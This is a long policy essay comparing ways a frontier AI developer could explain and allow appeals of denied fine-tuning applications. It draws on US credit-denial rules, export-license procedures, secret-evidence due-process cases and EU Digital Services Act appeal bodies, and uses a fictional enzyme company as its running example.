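In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses of what the OCC (2026) calls "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

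Better Markets objected that the OCC's AI guidance for banks ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Its director of AI, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank can call its processes credible if "a lender can't explain why an AI model denied an applicant credit" (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

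The criticism is a little too strong, because the OCC did mention the problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC accepts that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations and that AI's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. But it gave no instruction on the problem, and nothing in the framework requires a bank to stop using a model it can't explain. Better Markets is right that this leaves a lot to the bank.

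This is a warning for reformers who want AI developers to give reasons. A regulator could withdraw its interpretations in a day, but the underlying rule survived because changing it takes a formal process. A developer can drop its own promise even more easily than a regulator can withdraw a circular. Anthropic, for example, removed its published grounds for turning down cyber applicants by editing a web page.

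### Three versions of a denial notice

Oriel Enzymes is a fictional company with 12 employees. It designs phospholipases, enzymes that food companies use to refine vegetable oil, and it has applied to fine-tune a frontier model on its laboratory results. The developer has denied the application and could write to Oriel in several ways. The shortest letter is the kind that many applicants get now:

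> Thank you for your interest in fine-tuning. We cannot approve your application because it does not meet our eligibility requirements. You are welcome to apply again.

Oriel learns from this letter only that it was denied. It might conclude that the developer doesn't accept biology companies, or that Oriel is too small, and buy from someone else. A lender that sent such a letter without offering to supply the reasons would break the law.

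A second version gives the categories:

> We have denied your application to fine-tune our model. The principal reasons were company verification, biological risk in your training data, and account security. You may apply again after 30 days.

This is an improvement because Oriel now knows that its size and industry weren't the problem. It may respond by sending its certificate of incorporation, its biosafety policy and a description of its login system. The certificate might help, but the other two documents cover things the developer didn't ask about.

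The fully specific version would tell Oriel what the reviewer actually saw:

> We have denied your application of October 5 for three reasons. First, Northgate Checks, the vendor we use to verify companies, reported that your company closed in 2024. You can ask Northgate for a free copy of its record and dispute any error. Second, your training data file contains 212 enzyme sequences related to snake-venom toxins, and your application does not explain why you need them. Third, you wrote that two contractors would use the model on their own laptops, but for account security we require laptops that your company manages. If any of this is wrong or incomplete, you can reply within 30 days, and a reviewer who did not make this decision will consider your answer.

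Northgate has confused Oriel with a closed company of a similar name, and a link to the official register proves it. The sequences have an innocent explanation. Phospholipases are found in pig pancreas as well as snake venom, and the food industry has used the pig enzyme for years. One paragraph from Oriel's chief scientist should settle the matter. The developer is right about the laptops, and Oriel has to buy two.

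So the same letter lets Oriel correct a false record, explain something the reviewer misunderstood and fix a real weakness. A security team would most want to shorten the paragraph on venom, because it reveals what the data screen caught.

The second version would probably satisfy credit law. "Account security" is about as informative as "length of residence", which lenders can give as a reason without further explanation. The guidance in the CFPB's withdrawn 2023 circular was closer to the third version. A developer that only copied Regulation B would therefore leave Oriel guessing about two of its three problems, so it should give more specific reasons where it safely can. The CFPB's sample forms are still a useful starting point because they include separate templates for a denial, for an incomplete application and for telling applicants that they may ask for reasons.

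A specific letter takes longer to write, but most of the work is finding the facts, which the reviewer must already have done to make the decision. If the reviewer can't fill in the details, perhaps the developer shouldn't have denied the application. Catching such denials before the letter goes out may be the most valuable effect of a duty to give reasons, and it protects even applicants who would never have complained.

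### Where the comparison with lending fails

Lenders mostly worry that a borrower won't repay, not that the borrower wants to do harm. Someone who learns that their card balances were too high and pays them off usually becomes a safer borrower, but a fine-tuning applicant who learns that their stated purpose was unconvincing may simply rewrite it and remain just as dangerous. Lenders do face fraud, and in their notices they use phrases such as "unable to verify employment", which identify the failed check without describing how it works. A model developer could do the same for identity checks. But a fraudulent loan costs the lender roughly the amount lent, while a misused model may harm people who had no part in the decision to grant access.

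Lenders can also test their reasons against results. A bank with a hundred thousand old loans can check whether time in a job predicts repayment, and drop the factor if it doesn't. The bank doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, but it has plenty of information about those it approved. A developer may know of only a handful of approved customers who misused a fine-tuned model, and probably never discovers some of the others. It can tell Oriel exactly why it said no without having any evidence that companies like Oriel are riskier than the rest. A "specific and accurate" reason for denying fine-tuning access guarantees only that the developer is describing its own process honestly, whereas in credit someone has usually also checked that the factor matters.

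Specific reasons are still worth having, and they might help build the missing evidence. If a developer recorded one for each denial, it could later count how often applicants showed that the facts were wrong and which reasons failed most often. Regulation B requires lenders to keep applications and notices for 25 months in consumer cases and usually 12 months for business credit, partly so that examiners can review them.

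Enforcement is the other large difference. Lenders explain denials because a statute requires it, regulators inspect their files, and an applicant who gets no proper notice can sue for actual damages, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and legal fees. A developer that adopted the same notice voluntarily would face none of this. It could send Oriel the specific version in a quiet month and the uninformative one when applications piled up, and Oriel would have no way to insist on the specific one.

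## Denials on security grounds: export licenses and secret evidence

A model developer's position is more like that of an official who licenses exports of sensitive technology than that of a lender. These officials worry that a buyer will use the technology for weapons, and some of their evidence is secret. US export rules still give a denied applicant written reasons, a chance to reply before the denial is final, and an appeal.

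An export license is government permission to send a restricted item abroad. These items include software and technical knowledge as well as equipment, and many are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides on license applications.

### Four departments and 90 days

Suppose an American company wants to sell a high-speed camera to a foreign university. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would process its application under the rules in *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. BIS staff would examine the camera, its intended use, the reliability of everyone involved and any available intelligence. If the sale needs a license, the staff would have nine days to ask for missing information, approve the application, announce that they intend to deny it, or refer it to other departments.

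The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any license application, though they can leave routine types to BIS. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give written reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If it doesn't do so in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the case moves up through committees of increasingly senior officials. President Clinton set out this process in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995).

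| Stage | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that disagrees may escalate | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department that disagrees may escalate | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board, made up of cabinet members, votes | 11 | 85 |
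| A department that disagrees may go to the President | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to 90 days, the overall limit for deciding an application or referring it to the President. The rules set no deadline for the President. The limit also excludes time BIS spends waiting for answers from the applicant, consulting other governments or having officials check on the buyer, so the process can take much longer than 90 calendar days.

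Only departments can escalate a case. Larkfield can take part only at the lowest level, where the committee's chair considers any information the applicant presents in person at an open session.

Departments sometimes start a dispute just to see the evidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that BIS kept relevant information in several classified and unclassified systems that other departments couldn't easily search. Some officials in those departments told the auditors they had recommended denials to trigger the dispute process, because BIS shares more information during it. So an applicant could face an objection from an official who doesn't oppose the sale. A developer whose security and biology teams both review fine-tuning applications can avoid this by giving both teams the same file.

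### The letter before the denial

When BIS decides to deny an application, it must tell the applicant in writing within five days. This letter, the notice of intent to deny, must include:

- the decision and its basis in statute and regulation
- the specific considerations behind it, as far as national security and foreign policy allow
- any changes or restrictions that would let BIS reconsider
- the name of a BIS official who can discuss the case
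- the availability of an appeal

The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS announces a change of mind by the 45th day after the date of the letter, the denial becomes final without a second letter. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal, and must work out for itself when that period began.

In its letter to Larkfield, BIS might explain that the university's laboratory shares a building with a missile institute. Larkfield could reply that the camera is going to a different campus, or offer to install it in a building that American officials can inspect. BIS may pause the clock while the two sides negotiate.

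The timing is the main advantage over credit law, which lets a lender send its reasons after turning the applicant down. A reviewer is probably more willing to change a decision that isn't final yet. Waiting would also add little security risk for a model developer, since the applicant has no access to the fine-tuning service during those weeks. But if the developer wants to withdraw access from an existing customer, the customer could use a 20-day warning to finish whatever made the developer suspicious.

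The rules' weak point is the exception for national security and foreign policy. They set no minimum that BIS must disclose in every case, so a lawful denial letter could contain little more than a citation and a telephone contact. The foreign policy ground also extends to unclassified information, so BIS could withhold a reason because disclosing it would embarrass an ally.

### An appeal within the same bureau

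Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, appeals go to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS and may delegate the case to another BIS official. The applicant submits a full written argument and may request an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can refuse. The Under Secretary may also consider reports and recommendations that the applicant hasn't seen. The decision is final and must be in writing, with reasons. It must be issued "within a reasonable time", but there is no fixed deadline, and the denial normally stays in force until then.

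So someone other than the first decision-maker reviews the denial, but that person runs the organization that issued it. The arrangement is stranger for cases that have been escalated. The Secretary of Commerce chairs the cabinet-level board, so if the board rejected Larkfield's camera, Larkfield would be appealing to one of the Secretary's subordinates.

Congress has blocked most court challenges to export license denials. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code exempts export control from most of that act, including its sections on judicial review. The National Academies described a similar problem under the 1979 export law, when Commerce's decisions were nearly impossible to challenge effectively until Congress allowed limited review in 1988. By its own terms, Executive Order 12981 also creates no rights that anyone can enforce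 against the government, so Larkfield couldn't sue under it just because the departments missed the order's deadlines.

An applicant can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its legal powers. If such a case reaches a judge, the government may submit classified evidence to the judge alone.

### Removal from the Entity List

Larkfield is the applicant, but BIS suspects the university, which doesn't receive the notice of intent to deny and can't reply to it. The rules give a party under suspicion much less protection than an applicant, as the Entity List procedure shows.

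The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals that the government reasonably believes are involved, or might become involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a license to send them the items specified in their entries. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury maintains the list. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the current rules, the committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously. Three votes are therefore enough to add a university, and a single department can block its removal, unless another department escalates the case.

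A listed organization can ask for removal by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons and supporting information. The committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the request, unless all members agree to wait. The reply must state the decision and that it is final, but it doesn't have to give reasons. The rules explicitly exclude the ordinary appeal to the Under Secretary.

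*Changji Esquel* (2022) shows how limited court review can be. BIS had listed a Chinese cotton-spinning company over alleged forced labor, and the company argued that the export law didn't allow listings on human rights grounds. Because the listing was exempt from ordinary review, the company had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. The federal appeals court in Washington thought the company was unlikely to show this and refused to suspend the listing.

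An applicant for fine-tuning is closer to the university's position than to Larkfield's, because the person asking for access is also the person under suspicion. A developer that modeled its denial notices on the letter to exporters would be giving reasons to the people the export system prefers to keep uninformed. This seriously limits the comparison, though it matters less when the reasons for denial concern paperwork or account security than when they concern intent.

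### Approvals, returns and the backlog

BIS denied outright only 2 percent of the 37,943 applications it processed in fiscal year 2023, and took 38 days on average, according to MarineLink. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* puts the approval rate at 85 percent. The remaining 13 percent, or almost 5,000 applications, would mostly be ones that BIS "returned without action".

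BIS returns an application when the applicant supplies too little information or supplies it too late, according to *BIS Best Data Practices* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET warns that the approval rate depends on whether one counts returned applications. Leaving them out would raise the 2023 rate from 85 to about 98 percent. BIS must tell the applicant what was wrong and how to fix it, but the review of a resubmitted application starts over. Returned applications outnumbered denials by roughly six to one, so most unsuccessful applicants never received a notice of intent to deny or the right to reply.

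Denials and returns are more common when the buyer is on the Entity List, but a listing doesn't rule out a license. From 2018 to 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese parties, according to data reported by Export Compliance Daily (2024). Approvals fell abruptly under the second Trump administration. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* says that it granted only 16 new licenses for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, in unusual situations such as closing down operations in a sanctioned country. The appeal procedure had hardly changed. A fair procedure can correct mistakes in applying a policy, but it gives applicants little protection when the policy becomes stricter.

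The delays of 2025 and 2026 are a different problem, because waiting applicants have no decision to respond to. Early in 2025, some applications appeared in BIS's tracking system as "Hold Without Action". Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that BIS later sent some of them to other departments, though several industry lawyers believed it was still holding others.

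Official figures and exporters' accounts of the backlog differ widely:

| Source and period | Reported waiting time |
|---|---|
| BIS, fiscal year 2023 | 38 days on average |
| BIS, calendar year 2024 | 60 days on average |
| BIS, calendar year 2025 | 62 days on average, for about 30,500 applications |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, first half of 2025 | 76 days on average for certain chip exports to allies |
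| CSIS survey, January to March 2026 | More than 180 days on average at 56 percent of responding firms |

The survey, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* by the Washington think tank CSIS, has only 31 substantive responses, most of them from large semiconductor firms. Companies with bad experiences were also probably more likely to answer. The survey therefore can't show what happens to a typical application. BIS's average is also incomplete, because it counts only applications that BIS has finished processing. An application that has been pending for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it. A developer that publishes its average decision time should also publish how long its undecided applicants have been waiting.

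BIS describes its 2025 performance as expeditious, since 62 days is below the 90-day limit, and points to a government shutdown that lasted 43 days. It also had little spare capacity, since GAO found that applications rose 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, while the part of BIS that reviews them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. But staffing doesn't explain all the delays. Several companies told CSIS that BIS seemed to be holding finished reviews of exports to China until its leaders settled policy.

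Some of these companies hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. Smaller firms can't easily afford that. A separate survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), found that only 30 percent of respondents thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for other export control agencies. The council represents American companies that do business in China, so its members want more approvals as well as faster ones. Still, a detailed timetable helps applicants little if they have no way to enforce it.

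### How much a right to reply is worth

Critics say that the reasons given in export denials are thin and that appeals rarely succeed. The first criticism is plausible given how much the rules let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withhold. The second is hard to check because BIS's 2025 report doesn't give the number of replies or appeals, or divide the year's applications into approvals, denials and returns. The table of contents in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* lists a section on applications escalated between departments, but the 2025 report has no such section.

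A low success rate could mean that the Under Secretary doesn't like to overrule colleagues, that the first decisions were right, or that applicants' replies before the final denial had already led BIS to correct the obvious mistakes. If someone had confused Larkfield's university with another institution, they would ideally admit it at that stage, and Larkfield would never appear in the appeal statistics. To tell these explanations apart, BIS would have to publish how often a reply changed the outcome.

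The chance to reply before a denial becomes final is probably the most useful part of the export procedure, even when the bureau gives few reasons. A reply costs less than an appeal, it comes before officials would have to admit that a final decision was wrong, and the bureau's letter must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would help. Applicants still need an appeal in case a reviewer ignores a good reply, but an appeal to the head of the same bureau, with no deadline, serves that purpose poorly.

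BIS can also withhold all of these protections by leaving an application undecided. A developer could avoid this problem by letting applicants escalate once its deadline for a decision has passed. Automatically approving overdue applications would be simpler, but it would let an attacker gain access whenever reviewers were too busy to meet the deadline.

### What courts require when evidence is secret

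Under the US Constitution, the government can't take away someone's liberty or property without due process of law. This normally means telling the person why and listening to their answer. Courts have had to decide how much of this applies when the evidence is classified.

Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, intervened, and President Obama ordered the company to sell. Ralls had been able to present its side to the committee, but without seeing the evidence it needed to answer. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Ralls was entitled to know about the official action, see the unclassified evidence behind it and have a chance to rebut that evidence, but that the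 government could withhold classified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015, and no court ruled on whether the wind farms were a threat.

Ralls succeeded because it already owned the projects. Larkfield only hopes to sell a camera, and American courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. A denied fine-tuning applicant would have the same difficulty. More fundamentally, due process restricts governments, not private developers. *Ralls* is still a useful model for a voluntary rule because it separates the file into parts, so one secret document doesn't justify withholding the rest.

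That rule helps little when most of the important evidence is secret. Several cases over the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights in and over the United States, have raised this problem. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), 13 American citizens and permanent residents sued because the government wouldn't tell them whether or why they were on the list. A federal judge in Oregon held that this violated due process because the plaintiffs couldn't correct a mistake they knew nothing about. The judge ordered the government to give them notice and reasons, and suggested that it could protect secrets by providing an unclassified summary or by disclosing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance.

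The government then told seven of the 13 that they weren't on the list, and it gave the other six confirmation that they were, with summaries of its reasons. Seven people therefore learned that they could fly just because the government had to say whether they were listed, before anyone debated the quality of a summary.

Four of those still on the list returned to court in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), seeking the full reasons, the underlying evidence and a hearing where they could question witnesses. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them. It accepted that the freedom to travel was important and that the procedure might produce mistakes, but held that the summaries were sufficient given the government's interest in security. A summary can therefore satisfy the Constitution even if the person can't test the evidence it describes.

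An earlier case from the same court, *Al Haramain* (2012), is even less encouraging for people who want a decision overturned. The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon, relying partly on classified evidence. The court held that the Treasury had given inadequate notice and should have considered summarizing the evidence for the charity or showing it to a lawyer with a security clearance. But it upheld the main decision because it concluded that better procedures wouldn't have changed the result.

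A developer's summary of this kind might read, "We have information that a person who would use this model has tried to hide their employer." It doesn't identify the source or the method. An honest applicant could respond by documenting where each intended user works, although a short summary may not make clear which person the developer means.

### Lawyers who see the secret evidence

Special advocates are meant to help where a summary isn't enough. A special advocate is a lawyer with a security clearance whom a government law officer appoints to represent the interests of the person contesting the decision. The advocate reads the secret evidence, attends the closed part of the hearing, argues for more disclosure and challenges what remains secret. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found that a man facing deportation on security grounds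 had no effective way to contest the secret case against him. Canada adopted a similar system in 2008.

The basic weakness is that the advocate knows the allegations but generally can't discuss them with the person they concern. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate needs permission to communicate with that person, and asking for it may reveal the defense's thinking to the government. Suppose the evidence places someone at a meeting on March 3. The person may have a hospital record for that day but doesn't know the date matters, and the advocate can't ask. Lord Bingham, a senior British judge, compared the task to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". Advocates also struggle to find witnesses or independent experts who can deal with secret material. In 2011, dozens of special advocates told the British government that closed hearings were "inherently unfair".

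Britain's highest court partly addressed this in *AF (No 3)* (2009), a case about orders restricting the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. It held that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions, even if the evidence remains secret. In the example, the government might have to disclose the alleged meeting but not the informant who reported it.

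The court didn't extend this minimum to every case. In *Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer sued for discrimination after losing his security clearance because police had arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation. The court held that the government didn't always have to give him even the gist of the secret evidence. Losing a clearance is serious, but it isn't the same as losing one's liberty. A company denied access to fine-tuning would probably be in a position closer to Tariq's than to that of someone under virtual house arrest, so it couldn't expect judges to require that minimum.

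Special advocates would be disproportionate for most fine-tuning denials, which may result from an old address or a missing document. They make more sense for the few valuable applications that a developer rejects because of evidence it won't summarize. The developer could avoid part of the British problem by letting the advocate send the applicant written questions, mixed with routine ones so they don't reveal what matters.

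### De Mooy's proposal for government decisions

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce applied export controls directly to frontier AI, ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer instead of trying to identify the foreign nationals among them, and the shutdown lasted 19 days. These customers hadn't applied for anything or failed any vetting, and the regulations' procedure for license applicants gave them no notice or chance to reply.

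In August, De Mooy proposed standards for government reviews of frontier models. Reviewers should choose only from a limited set of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a delay for more evidence, and should explain each decision in writing against published standards. A developer that disagrees should receive the evidence and the reasoning, with only narrow redactions for national security. It should also be told how it can get the restriction lifted and be able to appeal to another government authority.

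De Mooy describes these as minimum rights that other regulated businesses already have, including those subject to export controls. That overstates the rights available under export controls. BIS has to disclose only what national security and foreign policy allow, so it can withhold more than a narrow redaction would. Appeals go to the head of BIS, and a company seeking removal from the Entity List has no appeal. De Mooy's proposal would go well beyond the export system, which makes it better for developers but harder to defend as established practice.

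The proposal also sets a maximum review period, after which a developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. That would prevent the open-ended waiting that exporters describe. But officials who run out of time might have to choose between allowing the release of a dangerous model and inventing a legal basis for blocking it. De Mooy would reduce this risk by letting reviewers order a fixed delay when they need more evidence.

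The right of appeal would belong to developers. De Mooy also wants published criteria for which organizations the government approves for early access, but doesn't spell out an appeal for those left off the list. RUSI, a British defense think tank, asks what recourse people have when a government's or company's access tier excludes them. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, wants Congress to require disclosure and access to courts whenever the government restricts a model. A court could at least provide a decision-maker outside the executive branch, although current export law might give it little power to review the merits.

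### What a developer could copy

A developer doesn't need a new law to copy most of these devices, but its versions would be weaker in some respects.

| Device | What a developer can do alone | What needs state power |
|---|---|---|
| Reply before a final denial | Send a provisional decision and wait 20 days | Making unwilling developers do the same |
| Written objections | Ignore an internal reviewer's objection unless it comes with reasons | Requiring a government agency to explain its objection |
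| Summary of secret evidence | Summarize its own records and, if the contract allows, a vendor's | Declassifying government information |
| Special advocate | Show its own evidence to an outside lawyer under a confidentiality agreement | Giving that lawyer a security clearance |
| Appeal to another authority | Promise by contract to follow an outside reviewer's decision | Binding a developer that made no such promise |
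| Checks on what applicants claim | Ask for documents, hold video calls and monitor the hosted model | Inspections through embassies and criminal penalties for lying |

The last row partly explains why BIS can negotiate with applicants. A license obtained with a false statement is void from the start, and the person who obtained it may face prosecution. A developer can cancel the access of someone who lied but can't prosecute them. BIS also completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, though only 54 took place before a license was issued. But BIS can't monitor how a camera is used after it leaves the country, while a developer that hosts a fine-tuned model can monitor every request.

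The private version would stop working if a denial rested on secret evidence. Suppose Oriel Enzymes, the fictional company whose fine-tuning application raised questions about snake-venom sequences, has corrected its company record, explained the sequences and bought the laptops. A US agency then warns the developer in confidence that one of Oriel's two contractors has worked for a front company. The developer can't repeat the warning, so it can't give Oriel an honest and specific reason for a denial.

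The developer could still describe acceptable changes, as the export letter does. It might offer access if only Oriel's employees use the model and each of them verifies their identity. Oriel could accept without learning about the warning, or reply that the contractors are essential and offer more information about them. This offer would be fairer than a bare refusal, and it would reduce the risk if the warning were true. It would also give the contractor a hint about the warning, so the developer would need to ask the agency first.

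But if the agency has confused the contractor with someone else, Oriel can't prove it without knowing what the agency believes. An outside reviewer appointed by the developer couldn't demand the agency's file. Only the government could release a summary or let a cleared lawyer see the file, and only an authority with power over the agency could make it correct the mistake. This situation could arise with Anthropic's highest tier of cyber access, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government.

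## Appeals: what content-moderation bodies show

Most fine-tuning denials probably don't rest on government secrets, so a developer could ask someone else to review them. Social media companies have the most experience with appeals. In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions with the platforms that made them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Act gives denied fine-tuning applicants no right of appeal. That didn't change in August 2026, when the EU decided to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). But a developer could voluntarily adopt appeal procedures like the platforms'.

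### The notice and the complaint

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a company that removes a post or suspends an account to send the user a statement of reasons. The company must give the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and why the content broke that rule. It must also disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to contest the decision. The statement must be specific enough for the user to do so effectively.

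Companies don't have to send this notice for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as ten thousand advertisements for counterfeit shoes from a network of fake accounts. Explaining each removal would waste effort and help the spammers adjust. A developer that received thousands of fine-tuning applications from fake companies could reasonably make the same exception. But an honest seller whom the platform mistakes for a spammer gets no explanation either. Article 20, which covers complaints, has no matching exception, so the seller can still complain after discovering the removal. A developer should likewise let applicants appeal even when it won't give them reasons.

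Under Article 20, a platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated. The platform must reverse its original decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. The Act sets no deadline in days. It also doesn't require a different person to review the case, so some complaints go back to the first decision-maker and aren't appeals in the strict sense.

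An appeal is also of little use if the user can't explain what went wrong. In October 2025, the European Commission's preliminary view was that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta offered changes, which became binding on November 30, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to make them. Evidence would matter even more in a fine-tuning appeal, where a company may need to attach an extract from an official register.

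### Taking the dispute outside

Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an outside body, with or without complaining to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies. In Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* lists independence from platforms and users, including financial independence, among the conditions for certification. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies, all currently free to users. The platform pays regardless of which side wins.

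Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the Centre handles disputes. The user fills in a short form, and staff check that the dispute is within the Centre's scope. The Centre then asks the platform for the content and gives it 30 days to respond. Reviewers compare the platform's decision with its policies and tell both sides the result. In December 2025, for example, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the photographer had blurred it as Meta's rules require. The Centre disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring the photo for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026.

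The Centre could decide this case because Meta had published a rule about nudity. Someone reviewing a fine-tuning denial would need a similar rule to judge it against, because if the developer's only stated rule is that it may refuse anyone, every denial complies with it.

Meta also created an outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. Users normally have to go through Meta's internal appeals first. The Board then chooses a few cases, usually ones that affect many people or raise an important question about Meta's policies. A panel studies the case, invites public comments and drafts a decision, which a majority of the full Board must approve. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out the decision but only has to consider and answer the broader recommendations that come with it.

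| | Internal complaint | Certified outside body | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | The affected user, or someone who reported the content | The same people | Users who have finished Meta's own process; Meta can also refer cases |
| Who decides | The platform's staff, with some automation | Reviewers at a body the user chooses | A panel of Board members, with the full Board's approval |
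| Who pays | The platform | The platform; the law allows a nominal fee for users | Meta, through a trust |
| How long it takes | No fixed limit | Up to 90 days, or 180 for very complex disputes | About 90 days for a standard case, up to 30 for an urgent one |
| Whether the result binds | Yes, the platform must act on its own finding | No, but the platform must engage in good faith | Yes for the case, no for recommendations |

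Meta's power to refer cases to the Oversight Board is useful because it allows outside review even when no user appeals. In February 2026, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account because of its name and profile picture, which showed Romanian fascist leaders. The owner never appealed, but Meta referred the case because it found such accounts hard to judge, according to the Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). A developer unsure how to treat security researchers who want to train a model on malware, for example, could likewise ask an outside reviewer before anyone complained.

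Account bans resemble access denials more than post removals do, since the user loses the whole service. The Oversight Board took five years to reach them. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, describes the Board's first review of Meta's approach to disabling accounts. Although the case involved severe threats against a journalist, the Board still raised due process concerns and criticized how Meta disables accounts more generally.

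### How often users win

Reviewers reverse from under a third to about nine-tenths of the decisions they examine, depending on the reviewer and the method of counting. The newest figure for internal complaints comes from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that adds up the largest platforms' own reports. The figures for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights.

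| Reviewer and period | Cases | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' internal systems, first two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Largest platforms' internal systems, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Outside bodies, disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, after seeing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
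| The same body, including cases where the platform sent nothing | 10,285 | 88% |
| User Rights, 2025 | Not given for concluded cases | 84% |
| Oversight Board, 2023 | 53 | About 90% |

The Board's figure mainly reflects how it chooses cases. The Board received roughly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and decided about one in 7,500. The figure also includes summary decisions, in which Meta reversed its original decision after the Board picked the case but before the Board ruled.

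At the Centre, most of the difference between 59 and 88 percent comes from disputes over suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150, and sided with the user in only about a third of those. In the other cases it closed, the platform had sent nothing to review, so the Centre issued a "default decision" for the user without examining whether the platform had been right.

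Platforms have given several reasons for not sending material, sometimes saying they can't find it. YouTube told Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, and that YouTube wouldn't share any without a data-sharing agreement. The two have since signed one, and the Centre has received its first YouTube content. A developer that promised outside review would need to settle data-sharing terms before the first appeal, because fine-tuning applications can include customer records and trade secrets.

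Winning an appeal doesn't always change the outcome, either. By User Rights' count, which includes cases where it agreed with the platform, TikTok ended up handling content as recommended in close to 90 percent of cases and Meta in around 13 percent. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions from the Centre about posts that platforms had left up. Most were in the groups' favor, but the Centre knows of only a handful that a platform carried out. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, concluded that the system works but depends on better cooperation and clearer law. The account suspension figures seem worse than that conclusion suggests.

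### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

Companies sometimes hope that an appeal will make people accept a decision even if the decision doesn't change. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested this in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020). In a large online experiment on automated content moderation, they compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. They asked participants how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed and how much control they felt they had.

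None of the designs improved any of these ratings, and the appeals participants wrote help explain why. Many participants disputed the particular decision, but others objected to the use of automation, to inconsistent enforcement or to moderation itself. A reviewer who can only decide whether the decision followed the rule can't do much about those objections.

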